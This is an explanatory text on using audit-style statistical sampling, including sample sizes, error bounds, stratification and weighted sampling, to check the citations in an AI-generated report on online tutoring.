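Similarly, the judge and the opposing lawyers may look up any case cited in a court filing, and one invented case can mislead the court or discredit the argument. Checking 30 citations at fifteen minutes each would take seven and a half hours. If nobody can spare the time, it is better to cut citations until someone can check all the rest.

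Many documents mix the two kinds of material. If a long medical overview contains one dosage table, the checkers verify the whole table and sample the rest. Auditors similarly set a lower materiality level for sensitive items, such as directors' pay.

### Choosing the risk of incorrect acceptance

The tolerable error is a limit on the report, but a sample can still mislead the checkers about whether the report is within it. So they also have to choose the risk of incorrect acceptance, and this depends on how much other evidence they have. Auditors relate the two with the audit risk model. Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor still approves them. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) describes it as a function of two other risks, which auditors often multiply:

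audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The risk of material misstatement comes from the company, whose business may be prone to errors and whose controls may fail to catch them. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss an error. If the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an account is materially wrong, the tests can have a detection risk of 0.05 / 0.50, or 10 percent. If the auditor has no prior reason to trust the account, the risk of material misstatement is set at 100 percent and detection risk must fall to 5 percent. With a 5 percent tolerable error rate and no errors in the sample, this raises the sample size from about 45 items to about 59.

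An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard divides the model further to account for the auditor's other tests. If those tests have a 30 percent chance of missing the misstatement, the auditor in the first example can accept a 33 percent risk that the sample misses it too. The appendix also assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. That is optimistic for citation checks, because a tired reader or a judge model may pass a source that doesn't support the claim.

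The main criticism of the model is that it treats judgments as probabilities. An auditor who writes "50 percent" usually hasn't counted anything, but the division turns this guess into an exact-looking 10 percent. The inputs also affect one another. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) compares two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently more prone to error. More misstatements will get through the controls at that firm, so the auditor can't assess the controls separately from the firm's proneness to error and then multiply the two. The problem is probably worse for an AI system that checks its own citations. If the same model writes and checks, the misunderstanding that caused an error may also keep the model from detecting it.

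A further objection is that the model calculates the wrong probability. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, points out that it gives the chance, before the work starts, that a material error exists and the auditor misses it. After a clean result, the auditor wants to know how likely it is that the accounts are still materially wrong. With a prior risk of 50 percent and a detection risk of 10 percent, 5 in 100 audits miss a material error and another 50 correctly find none. So 5 of the 55 clean results are wrong, which is about 9 percent rather than the 5 percent the model gives. Reducing this to 5 percent would require a detection risk of about 5.3 percent. Leslie's formula is also a simplification, since it assumes that accounts contain either no error or exactly a material amount.

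The PCAOB's appendix responds to the charge of false precision by saying that the model is not meant as a complete mathematical formula. Auditors judge these risks whether or not they write their judgments down, and some prefer to make them explicit. The Journal of Accountancy summary gives some evidence that they can do this sensibly, reporting that auditors in a series of cases took their earlier risk assessments into account when making later ones.

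Bayesian statisticians build the judgment into the calculation. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the auditor state how likely each possible error rate seems before sampling, then update this with the sample. *Priors in a Bayesian audit* (Wetzels, 2021) suggests using information such as last year's audit. This approach makes the assumptions easy to see and dispute, but prior judgment can justify a smaller sample only when there is information to support it. When Leslie treated every error rate from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely, a sample of 100 with no errors left a 4.7 percent chance that the true rate was 3 percent or more. The ordinary sampling calculation gives almost the same risk, 4.8 percent.

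The checkers of the tutoring report have very little prior evidence and no audited reports by the same system on similar questions, so they give prior evidence no weight and set the risk of incorrect acceptance at 5 percent. The PCAOB mentions the same figure for an auditor who assesses the other risks at their maximum and has no other relevant tests. The figure is partly a convention. Leslie observed that the 5 percent in an earlier version of the appendix seemed to have become a standard, although it was probably only an illustration. A more careful choice would weigh the harm of accepting a bad report against the work of doing more checks.

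The tolerable error rate of 5 percent also fits auditing practice. For tests of controls, the PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5 percent or possibly less when auditors want a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10 percent or more when they have other evidence. In the example, the two figures mean that if 20 or more of the 400 background pairs are wrong, the checkers should have at most a one in twenty chance of accepting the report based on the sample.

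## Choosing a sample size and reading the result

The checkers can now work out how many pairs to check from the list of 400 background pairs, the limit of 20 wrong pairs and the 5 percent risk of incorrect acceptance. Under the simplest plan, they accept the report only if every sampled pair passes. Some auditors call this discovery sampling, according to the AICPA guide.

If a share p of a very long list is wrong, one random draw picks a sound pair with probability 1 − p. Two draws both pick sound pairs with probability (1 − p)², and n draws all do so with probability

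(1 − p)^n

The checkers want this to be at most 0.05 when p is at the limit. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5 percent this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so they need 59 checks. The table shows the number of checks needed for other error rates. Its last column is for a list of 400 pairs, which needs a slightly different formula, explained below.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, very long list | Shortcut, 3/p | Checks needed, list of 400 |
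|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 28 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 55 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 211 |

In a long list, halving the error rate you want to rule out roughly doubles the work. At fifteen minutes a check, ruling out an error rate of 5 percent takes about 15 hours, and ruling out 1 percent takes about 75.

The shortcut works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It also works in reverse, so if n random checks all pass, the error rate is probably below 3/n. In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest give an easy way to remember the rule. A sample is large enough if, at the error rate in question, it would contain three bad items on average. Such a sample will contain at least one bad item about 95 percent of the time.

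Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only injury rates above about 3 percent.

None of this requires the errors to be scattered evenly through the report. Fifteen of the 20 wrong pairs might cite the same document, and a random draw would still be as likely to include one of the 20. (Errors that occur together matter more when the checkers want to draw conclusions about other reports by the same system.)

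### Why the length of the list matters less than it seems

The formula (1 − p)^n is exact only if the checkers return each pair to the list after drawing it. In practice they draw 60 different pairs, and each sound pair they remove leaves the wrong ones slightly more concentrated among the rest. If D of the N pairs on the list are wrong, the chance that n different pairs all pass is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

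This is the hypergeometric formula, and spreadsheets have a function for it. In Excel, HYPGEOM.DIST(0, 60, 20, 400, TRUE) gives the chance that a sample of 60 contains none of 20 wrong pairs in a list of 400. The answer is 3.6 percent, compared with 4.6 percent from the simpler formula. A sample of 55 would raise the risk to 4.8 percent, so the budget of 60 is just large enough for the checkers' limit.

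For anyone without a spreadsheet, Aslam and colleagues recommend an approximation for the sample size at 95 percent confidence:

(N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))

With 400 pairs and 20 errors, the formula gives 390.5 × 0.139, or 54.3, which rounds up to 55, the correct sample size. The result is provably never too small, and at this confidence level it is at most three too large.

The sample size needed to rule out an error rate depends little on the length of the list, unless the list is very short. If 5 percent of a list of 4,000 pairs is wrong, the checkers need 58 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error, only three more than for a list of 400. In a plan that tolerates one error in the sample, the AICPA guide gives a sample size of 93 for a population of 5,000 and 87 for 500, but 64 for 100 and 45 for 50. Sampling from a list of 50 would therefore save only five checks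 compared with checking the whole list.

Detecting a fixed number of errors, rather than a fixed rate, takes more checks in a longer list. Twenty wrong pairs make up 5 percent of a list of 400 but only 0.5 percent of a list of 4,000, where finding at least one takes 556 checks. The checkers therefore have to know whether their limit is a rate or a number. The head teachers would stop trusting the report at about 30 wrong pairs in 400. In a report ten times as long, they might accept 300, or they might still object to 30.

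Rules that set a fixed percentage do not account for this difference. Aslam and colleagues criticise laws that require officials to audit, for example, 1 percent of voting precincts. By the rule of three, a 1 percent audit is enough only if at least 300 precincts are corrupt. A rule to check 15 percent of a report's citations has the same fault. If five of 100 pairs are wrong, 15 checks will miss all five about 44 percent of the time. In a report with 4,000 pairs, the same rule would require 600 checks, roughly ten times as many as needed to rule out a 5 percent error rate.

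### What 60 clean checks show

The chance of catching an error depends heavily on how many there are. For 60 checks from the list of 400, the hypergeometric formula gives:

| Wrong pairs among the 400 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 96% |

A sample of 60 will probably expose errors that are common in the report, but it will probably miss an error that occurs only once. To have a 95 percent chance of including one particular wrong pair, the checkers would have to examine 380 of the 400 pairs, so they might as well examine them all. This is the main reason for taking the key pairs out of the list and checking every one.

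If all 60 pairs pass, the checkers can calculate an upper error bound, which is the largest number of wrong pairs in the list that would still leave more than a 5 percent chance of a clean sample. That chance is just over 5 percent with 18 wrong pairs and 4.2 percent with 19, so the bound is 18 pairs, or 4.5 percent of the list. The formula for a very long list gives 4.9 percent. Both bounds are below the limit, so the sample supports accepting the background material.

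The bound has 95 percent confidence because this method gives a figure below the true number of errors in at most one sample in 20. The bound is not an estimate of how many pairs are wrong. There may be no errors or 18, all among the 340 unchecked pairs.

Sixty clean checks are not enough to conclude that a report probably has no errors at all. Wright (1990), in *When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample*, showed that confidence in this stronger claim can't exceed the fraction of the list in the sample. Here that fraction is 60/400, or 15 percent, which is also the chance of catching the error if only one pair on the list is wrong.

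### Drawing the pairs at random

These calculations hold only if the checkers pick pairs at random. The pairs are already numbered, so a computer can pick 60 different numbers. The checkers should save the program and its seed, the number that fixes its sequence of random choices, so that someone else can reproduce the draw.

Auditors also use systematic selection, in which they choose a random starting point and then take, for example, every tenth item. This works unless the list has a pattern that matches the interval. The AICPA guide gives the example of a payroll that lists each crew leader followed by nine workers, where a sample of every tenth employee contains either all the crew leaders or none. An AI-written report can have similar patterns. If the tutoring report describes each trial in five consecutive pairs, covering the setting, number of pupils, method, result and cost, a sample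 of every fifth pair might cover only costs.

A block sample, such as every citation on four chosen pages, is also weak. Pairs on the same page tend to share sources and subject matter, so checkers learn less from them than from the same number of scattered pairs. In an example from the AICPA's guide, an auditor examines every payment voucher from three days of the year. This counts as a sample of three from about 250 business days, however many vouchers it includes.

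Most people who check a few citations do it haphazardly, clicking on links without a plan. Auditors also select items haphazardly, and the PCAOB accepts this as a way to get a representative sample. But nobody can calculate the probability of choosing a given set of items this way, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022) rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling.

Haphazard samples also tend to be biased, even when people try to avoid it. The bias seems to come from habits they don't notice, such as choosing items that stand out or are easy to reach. Some sampling experts have recommended compensating with a sample up to twice as large. *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population characteristics* (Hall, Herron and colleagues, 2001) tested this advice by having 142 participants pick haphazard samples from two populations. Hall and Herron later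 urged auditors to reconsider their heavy reliance on haphazard sampling and to select at random for critical applications.

A larger sample helps little if the checker keeps avoiding the same items. Suppose 100 of the 400 pairs cite sources behind a paywall, and 16 of the 20 wrong pairs are among them. A checker who skips paywalled sources will draw 60 pairs from the other 300, which contain four errors. That sample has about a 41 percent chance of containing no errors, compared with 3.6 percent for a random sample of 60 from the whole list. Doubling it to 120 still leaves a 13 percent chance of missing every error.

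### Sampling chapter by chapter

A random sample may happen to contain very few pairs from one part of the report. The checkers can prevent this by stratifying, which means dividing the list into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Auditors often group items by value, or by a characteristic linked to error, such as how long a debt has been unpaid. Checkers could group pairs by chapter, topic or type of source, or separate claims that contain numbers from those that don't.

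The background pairs in the tutoring report might divide like this:

| Chapter | Pairs | Sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| History of online tutoring | 160 | 24 |
| Research methods and findings | 120 | 18 |
| Costs and staffing | 60 | 9 |
| Experience in other countries | 60 | 9 |

The checkers sample 15 percent of the pairs in each chapter. If 20 wrong pairs are spread evenly through the report, stratifying barely changes the chance of missing them all, which stays at about 3.6 percent. If all 20 are in the chapter on costs, stratifying cuts that chance to 1.8 percent, because the checkers are certain to examine nine pairs there. When the checkers sample the same share of every chapter, the simple bound for the whole list remains a close approximation.

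A clean result for one chapter is much weaker evidence than a clean result for the whole report. If a reviewer checks nine of the 60 pairs in the costs chapter and finds no errors, the upper bound is still 15 wrong pairs, or 25 percent of the chapter. Anyone who intends to rely on that chapter alone needs a larger sample from it.

The checkers may take more pairs from a chapter they distrust, but they then have to project each chapter's errors separately, as the PCAOB and the FRC require of auditors. For example, they might draw 30 pairs from the costs chapter and 30 from the 340 pairs elsewhere, and find six errors, all in the costs chapter. Pooling the results would give an error rate of 10 percent and a projection of 40 wrong pairs. The correct projection is 12, because the six errors came from half the costs chapter and the sample from the other chapters had none. Taking more of the sample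 from one chapter also weakens the evidence about the others. Here, 30 clean checks among 340 pairs leave an upper bound of 30 wrong pairs, which is more than the checkers will tolerate in the whole report.

These methods count every pair equally. Giving some pairs more weight than others requires a different kind of sample and a different bound.

### When the sample contains errors

The error rate in the sample is the best single estimate of the error rate in the list. Auditors project the sample result to the population to estimate the number of errors. In an AS 2315 example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is one twentieth of the items, so the auditor divides $3,000 by 1/20 and projects an overstatement of $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors from items examined in full and compares the total with tolerable misstatement.

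A projection below the limit is not enough for acceptance, because the sample may have a lower rate of error than the whole account. If an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, the PCAOB considers a projection of $10,000 reasonably safe. A projection close to $50,000 may leave too high a risk that the true misstatement is over the limit. Under the standard, auditors use their judgment for projections in between.

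With a statistical sample, the checkers can calculate the risk. The chance that a sample of n pairs contains exactly k errors is

C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the checkers find one error, they add the chances of finding none and one, then look for the largest D that keeps the total above 5 percent. For two errors they add three chances, and so on. The results for a sample of 60 are:

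| Errors in the sample | Projected wrong pairs among the 400 | Upper bound, list of 400 | Upper bound, very long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 (4.5%) | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7 | 28 (7.0%) | 7.7% |
| 2 | 13 | 38 (9.5%) | 10.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 47 (11.8%) | 12.4% |

The AICPA's printed table for large populations agrees with the last column to within 0.1 of a percentage point.

A single error is therefore enough to prevent checkers from accepting the report. It projects to only seven wrong pairs, well under the limit of 20, but the true number could be as high as 28. The PCAOB's example of 60 items doesn't mention the case of exactly one failure, so this conclusion rests on the formula. If 20 of the 400 pairs were wrong, the sample would contain one error or none about 17 percent of the time, so checkers who accepted the report with one error would be running more than three times the risk they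 had chosen.

The checkers should calculate these bounds exactly. A common textbook method adds a margin based on the bell curve to the sample rate, but when the sample has no errors the margin is zero, as if the checkers had proved the whole list correct. Other approximations fail less obviously. *Exact Optimal Confidence Intervals for Hypergeometric Parameters* (Wang, 2015) showed that for lists of known length, the commonly used approximate intervals can be much less reliable than their stated confidence level, whatever the sample size.

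Auditors have strict rules about dismissing an error as a fluke. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, a standard on evaluating audit results, they may not assume that an error is isolated. The FRC lets them treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. They may then leave it out of the projection, but they must still count its own effect. In the report, an unusually confusing source would not be enough reason to dismiss a wrong pair, because other pairs may cite sources that are just as confusing.

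If two wrong pairs cite the same long government report, the checkers can look up every other pair that cites it, as the FRC suggests auditors do when errors share a feature. This is an efficient way to find more errors. But removing those pairs from the list afterwards and reporting that the rest of the sample was clean would be misleading. The checkers chose the group because it contained the errors, so a new bound for the remaining pairs would look better than it should.

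### Larger samples that allow for some errors

The plan that allows no errors is cheap but rejects many good reports. If only eight of the 400 pairs are wrong, which is 2 percent and well within the limit, a sample of 55 will be clean just 30 percent of the time. The checkers can make incorrect rejection less likely by taking a larger sample and allowing an error or two in it:

| Errors allowed | Checks needed, very long list | Checks needed, list of 400 | Chance of passing with 8 wrong pairs in 400 |
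|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 85 | 47% |
| 2 | 124 | 112 | 60% |

All three plans keep the risk of incorrect acceptance at or below 5 percent when the error rate is 5 percent. The checkers have to choose one before they start. The second plan takes 105 checks, including the 20 key pairs, which is over the budget of 80, so they use the first and accept that it may reject a good report.

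The required sample size grows quickly as the expected error rate approaches the tolerable rate. For a tolerable rate of 5 percent, the AICPA guide gives a sample size of 93 if the auditor expects about 1 percent of items to be wrong, 181 for 2 percent and 361 for 3 percent. It includes the largest figures only as illustrations and describes tests of that size as unlikely to be worth their cost.

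When auditors expect an error rate above the limit, they generally skip the test and look for other evidence. People checking an AI-written report may well be in this position. If its citations fail as often as those of the best model in the PwC measurements, about 14 of the 60 sampled pairs will be wrong. It would make more sense to repair the report first and then sample the repaired version.

### Accepting, extending, correcting or checking everything

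If all 60 sampled pairs pass and all 20 key pairs are correct, the checkers can accept the cited claims. They report the result with its bound: "no errors in 60 randomly chosen pairs, so probably no more than 18 among the 400".

If the sample contains an error, auditors may want to check more pairs. They can legitimately do so if they wrote down in advance when they would extend the sample, by how many pairs, and what result would then count as a pass. Without such a rule, they could keep adding pairs until the result looked acceptable, and each extension would give a bad report another chance to pass.

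Another option is to correct the report and sample it again. The usual mistake is to correct only the errors in the sample. If the checkers find and fix three wrong pairs in a sample of 60, the other 340 pairs are still unchecked. At the rate in the sample, about 17 of those are wrong, and there could be as many as 44. AS 2810 addresses the same mistake in accounts. It requires auditors to add up their best estimate of the total errors in what they have tested, including projected errors, and not just the errors they have identified.

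A useful correction therefore covers the whole list. When a company's managers have reviewed and corrected an account, the PCAOB expects the auditor to evaluate whether they made the corrections properly and whether any errors remain. For the tutoring report, someone would have to check all 400 pairs for the kinds of error found in the sample. If a language model does this, it may introduce new errors, including in pairs that were correct. The checkers then freeze the revised report, list its pairs again and draw a new random sample from the full list. They would learn little from reusing the first 60 pairs, because those have had the most attention. They also can't count the old results towards the new sample, because those results describe the earlier version.

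Repeating this cycle has the same danger as extending a sample without a rule. A report that still has 20 wrong pairs passes a sample of 60 about 3.6 percent of the time, but if its authors make only superficial changes and resubmit it five times, it has about a 17 percent chance of passing at least once. The checkers should ask what has changed before they draw another sample, and report the earlier failures along with the final result.

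Checking the remaining 340 pairs would take 85 hours. That may be worthwhile for a document that many schools will use, and cutting chapters that the decision doesn't depend on would leave fewer pairs to check. If nobody has the time, the checkers can follow auditors, who limit their opinion or decline to give one when they can't get enough evidence. They could tell the head teachers that all 20 key pairs are sound but that the background chapters failed the test, so nobody should use those chapters without looking up the sources.

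## Sampling claims in proportion to their importance

The sample of 60 gives each of the 400 background pairs the same chance of selection. But if the tutoring report understates the cost of training staff, a school may overspend, whereas a wrong date in the history chapter will probably harm nobody. Auditors face the same problem with large and small debts. They use monetary unit sampling, which makes an item's chance of selection proportional to its recorded value. *Statistical Models and Analysis in Auditing* (1989), by a panel of the US National Research Council, surveys the method and the mathematics behind it.

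### Selecting dollars

The auditor selects individual dollars and checks the items they belong to. Suppose a company's customers owe it $1 million and the auditor wants to make 50 selections:

1. The auditor lists the debts with a running total, so that each debt covers a range of dollars. If the first debt is $3,000 and the second is $9,000, the second covers dollars 3,001 to 12,000.
2. Dividing the total by the number of selections gives the interval, here $20,000.
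3. A random number between 1 and 20,000 gives the starting point, say 7,300.
4. The auditor selects dollar 7,300 and every 20,000th dollar after it: 27,300, 47,300 and so on.
5. The auditor checks the whole of each debt that contains a selected dollar. Dollar 7,300 falls in the second debt, so that debt is in the sample.

A debt's chance of selection is its size divided by the interval. With a $20,000 interval, a $2,000 debt has a 10 percent chance and a $10,000 debt has a 50 percent chance. A debt of $20,000 or more is always selected because it can't fit between two selected dollars. According to the panel's report, auditors in practice examine debts larger than the interval separately. They should also separately examine items recorded at zero, which contain no dollars to select.

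### Selecting points

Claims have no recorded value, so the checkers give each pair a weight in points. Suppose the weights of the 400 background pairs add up to 1,000:

| Kind of pair | Weight | Number of pairs | Total points | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure or finding that schools would use in planning | 20 | 8 | 160 | 100% |
| Support for a secondary conclusion | 5 | 112 | 560 | 30% |
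| Background detail | 1 | 280 | 280 | 6% |

The checkers will tolerate 50 points of error, or 5 percent of the total. At 95 percent confidence, the number of selections is

n = 3.0 × 1,000 / 50 = 60

and the interval is 1,000 / 60, or 16.7 points. The factor 3.0 comes from the rule of three, with points in place of pairs.

The checkers shuffle the list first, so that no pattern in the report can match the interval. If the random start is 7.4, they check the pairs that contain points 7.4, 24.1, 40.7 and so on. A pair worth 20 points sometimes contains two selected points, so 60 selections usually give about 58 different pairs. Every pair needs a weight above zero, or it could never be selected.

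### Taint and the Stringer bound

If a company records a debt at $400 but the customer owes $300, a quarter of the recorded amount is wrong. Auditors call this fraction the item's taint. A claim's taint is the fraction of its weight that is wrong.

Measuring taint lets the checkers record partial support instead of forcing it into a yes or a no. They could give a taint of 0 to a pair that passes, 0.5 to one whose source supports part of the claim but not a number or qualification that a reader might act on, and 1 to one with no support. This scale is cruder than an auditor's, because the checkers have to judge how wrong a claim is, while an auditor can calculate the error by subtraction. A claim that gives the right price in the wrong currency should have a taint of 1, even though it is arguably half right, because a school that relied on it would get the whole cost wrong. As with the earlier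 definitions, the checkers fix the scale before they open any sources.

To turn taints into an upper error bound, auditors most often use a formula that Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented in 1963. He had developed it with Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton. With the taints in order from largest to smallest, the Stringer bound is

interval × [F₀ + (F₁ − F₀) × t₁ + (F₂ − F₁) × t₂ + …]

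Here t₁ is the largest taint, t₂ the second largest, and so on. At 95 percent confidence, Fₖ is the average number of errors per sample at which a sample would contain k or fewer errors just 5 percent of the time. F₀ is 2.996, F₁ is 4.744 and F₂ is 6.296.

If all the selected pairs pass, only the first term remains, and the bound is 2.996 × 16.67, or about 50 points. This is just within the limit, so the checkers can accept the background material. The bound is this high because the formula assumes that any errors the sample missed could have a taint of 1.

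Now suppose one 5-point pair is half wrong and the rest pass. The bound becomes

16.67 × (2.996 + 1.748 × 0.5) = 64.5 points

which is above the limit. The pair itself contains only 2.5 points of error, but it raises the bound by 14.6. Because it was one selection out of 60, the checkers project its taint to a full interval, which gives 8.3 points. The other 6.2 points are an extra allowance for sampling risk. A half-wrong 1-point pair would raise the bound by the same amount, since it would also represent a full interval.

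But the checkers examine every pair heavier than the interval, so they add any error in those pairs at its actual size. A half-wrong 20-point pair would add 10 points, bringing the bound to 60.

As with the simplest uniform plan, the checkers can therefore accept only a sample with no errors. They would have to plan from the start for 78 selections to allow one half-wrong pair, or 95 to allow one that was entirely wrong.

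### Why the usual margin of error fails

Adding a margin based on the bell curve to the sample's average taint can give a bound that is too low. In the example with one half-wrong pair, the average taint over 60 selections is 0.0083, which projects to 8.3 points. The usual one-sided 95 percent margin adds 13.7, for a bound of 22 points. The checkers would then easily accept the report, even though a sample of 60 with no errors can rule out only error totals above about 50 points.

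The method fails because most of the taints are zero. The checkers estimate the margin from the variation in the sample, which is small when there are few errors. A sample that happens to contain too few errors therefore makes both the estimate and the margin too small.

This can badly mislead auditors. The panel's report includes calculations from Frost and Tamura (1987) in which 1 percent of items are wrong and the auditor samples 100. The true error should have exceeded the upper end of a 95 percent interval 2.5 percent of the time, but it did so 48.5 percent of the time. Increasing the sample to 800 reduced this only to 14.4 percent. These figures are for samples of whole items, but sampling dollars doesn't solve the problem. Neter and Loebbecke built test populations from real audit data and drew 600 samples of 100 from each. In one population with 1 percent of items wrong, 95.4 percent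 of the intervals from dollar samples should have contained the true value, but only 49.7 percent did.

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) reports a more recent test with items scored 0, ½ or 1, the same three scores the checkers use. It went through every possible outcome for a range of populations. With 30 items, the standard nominal 95 percent interval based on Student's t, which is meant to allow for small samples, contained the true average only 31 percent of the time for the worst population.

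### How far the Stringer bound can be trusted

In many simulations, the Stringer bound's true confidence was at least the stated level, and often well above it. But its mathematical justification is incomplete, and the panel could not find a satisfactory explanation of the formula in the auditing literature, even an intuitive one.

*Modified Stringer bounds* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 2000) summarises what mathematicians had proved about the Stringer bound by then. For large samples, the bound's true confidence is at least as high as its stated confidence when the stated confidence is 50 percent or more. Below 50 percent it can be lower, but auditors have little use for such levels. For samples of ordinary size, there was only a partial result by Bickel, which holds under certain conditions. With 60 selections and a stated confidence of 95 percent, Bickel's formula guarantees a true confidence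 of only about 4 percent. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) still described the bound's true confidence at the levels auditors use as unknown.

Because the bound is conservative, it can greatly overstate small errors and lead the auditor to reject sound accounts. The panel applied six bounds to one hypothetical sample of 100 dollars with a single taint of 0.25. Stringer's was the highest, at 3.4 percent of the total, and the lowest was 1.5 percent. Several of the lower bounds, however, depend on an assumed pattern of errors or on the auditor's prior beliefs.

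Pap and van Zuijlen recommend a simpler method that has been proved valid for every sample size. It randomly counts each taint as either a full error or no error, so a taint of 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of counting as a full error. The auditor then uses an ordinary bound for counts. In the example, the checkers would toss a coin over the half-wrong pair. Heads would give a bound of about 79 points and tails about 50, so whether they accepted the report would depend on the toss. The checkers would have trouble defending that decision to the head teachers, and they might be tempted to toss again.

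A better alternative comes from a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. In 2026 Vlassis and Thomas proved that it gives a valid upper bound on an average for every sample size. To calculate the bound, the checkers add one imaginary item with a taint of 1 to the sample. They then average all the taints using random weights, chosen so that every way of dividing the total weight is equally likely. They repeat this many times, and the bound is the value that 95 percent of the averages fall below.

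Gaffke's method gives 48.7 points for a clean sample of 60 and 59.5 points for the sample with one half-wrong pair. The second figure is lower than Stringer's, but the report still fails. Abraham has published free software that calculates the bound exactly. It produces two-sided intervals, so checkers who want a one-sided risk of 5 percent should request a 90 percent interval and use its upper end. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) shows that the underlying test can be improved slightly, though this has not yet led to a generally useful tighter interval.

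The proof assumes independent selections, but points at fixed intervals are not quite independent. Checkers who want the full guarantee can examine the eight heaviest pairs separately and draw points from the rest one at a time, allowing repeats.

### Where the weights come from

All these bounds are in points, so they are only as meaningful as the weights. The checkers could set the weights in three ways.

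One way to score a claim's importance is by its position in the argument, extending the tracing that identified the key pairs. A claim that supports several later conclusions gets more points than one that supports none. This takes time, and it can miss claims whose role in the report is unclear.

Another way to weight a claim is to estimate how much money would be lost by acting on it if it is false. If a wrong training cost would lose a school about four times as much as a wrong staffing ratio, the training cost gets four times the weight. These weights are the closest to the dollar amounts auditors use and the easiest to defend, but for most background claims no one can estimate the loss.

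The checkers could also ask readers to rate the claims' importance. A head teacher who spends 20 seconds on each of the 400 claims would finish in a little over two hours. Readers know which claims they will use, but they may give a low rating to a technical assumption that several other claims depend on. A sensible compromise is to weight the figures that schools will plan with by the cost of an error, and every other claim by how much the argument depends on it. A head teacher can then look for weights that seem too low.

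Whichever method they use, the checkers should base each claim's weight on the most harm it could do, not the harm they expect. The Stringer bound assumes that the error in an item never exceeds its recorded value. Election auditors also have to assume a maximum error. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes audits that select batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each batch could contain. It also discusses a New Jersey law that lets auditors assume no more than 20 percent of the votes in a district were counted for the wrong candidate. Under that assumption, a wrong election result must involve errors in many districts, which are easier to find than errors in a few. If one district could contain a larger error, the audit would be weaker than it seemed. Similarly, a claim with a weight of 1 that could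 do 20 points of harm makes the bound too low.

The party whose work is under review should not set the weights. Companies do record the amounts that auditors use for selection, but a company that overstates a debt also makes that debt more likely to be in the sample. An AI system or its developer could call a claim minor and still rely on it heavily. Cutting a pair from 20 points to 1 would reduce its chance of selection from certainty to about 6 percent. Inflating the weights of sound claims would also make other claims less likely to be checked. Raising ten sound pairs from 1 point to 20, with the budget still at 60 selections, would increase the interval to 19.8 points and reduce the chance of selection by about a sixth for every other pair lighter than the interval.

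People have an interest in which items a sample favours even when no AI system is involved. Cohen and Naus (2007), in *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims*, point out that an agency trying to recover overpayments would welcome a sample with many large claims, because these have more room for overpayment, while the other side would prefer small ones.

Two people should therefore set the weights independently of the report's author and save them with the list before anyone draws the random start. Where they disagree, they can use the higher weight and recalculate the total. They should not do this too freely, because every extra point widens the interval or requires more checks. (The best weights against someone who hides errors deliberately are a separate problem.)

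### Weighted or uniform sampling

The two methods are good at finding different errors. For the same list of 400 pairs and 60 selections, their chances of including at least one wrong pair are roughly:

| Wrong pairs | Points in error | Uniform sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs of 20 points | 60 | 39% | 100% |
| 10 pairs of 5 points | 50 | 81% | 97% |
| 50 pairs of 1 point | 50 | over 99.9% | 95% |
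| 20 pairs of 1 point | 20 | 96% | 71% |

The weighted sample has at least about a 95 percent chance of catching 50 points of error, however they are divided among the pairs. The uniform sample has that chance of catching 20 wrong pairs, whichever they are.

The two kinds of sample also differ when they turn up no errors. After 60 clean checks in a uniform sample, up to 18 pairs may still be wrong, and they could contain around 200 points of error if they are the heaviest unchecked pairs. After a clean weighted sample, the upper bound is 50 points of error, but that could still be nearly 50 wrong pairs of 1 point each.

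To be certain instead of 95 percent confident, the checkers would have to check pairs from the heaviest down until the unchecked pairs held no more than 50 points, which would take 350 checks. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison to explain why auditors accept some risk. In the paper's simulations, selecting transactions by value gave noticeably better results than uniform selection. Its method can also stop sampling as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

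Shekhar and colleagues also use an AI system to score how likely each transaction is to be wrong, and these scores guide the selection. They keep the scores separate from the weights, which measure how much an error matters, not how likely it is. If a high score makes a transaction more likely to enter the sample, they scale down its result to compensate, so the conclusion remains valid even if the scores are poor. A judge model could guide the selection of claim-source pairs in the same way. Increasing the weights of suspicious pairs would be a mistake, because the bound would no longer measure harm.

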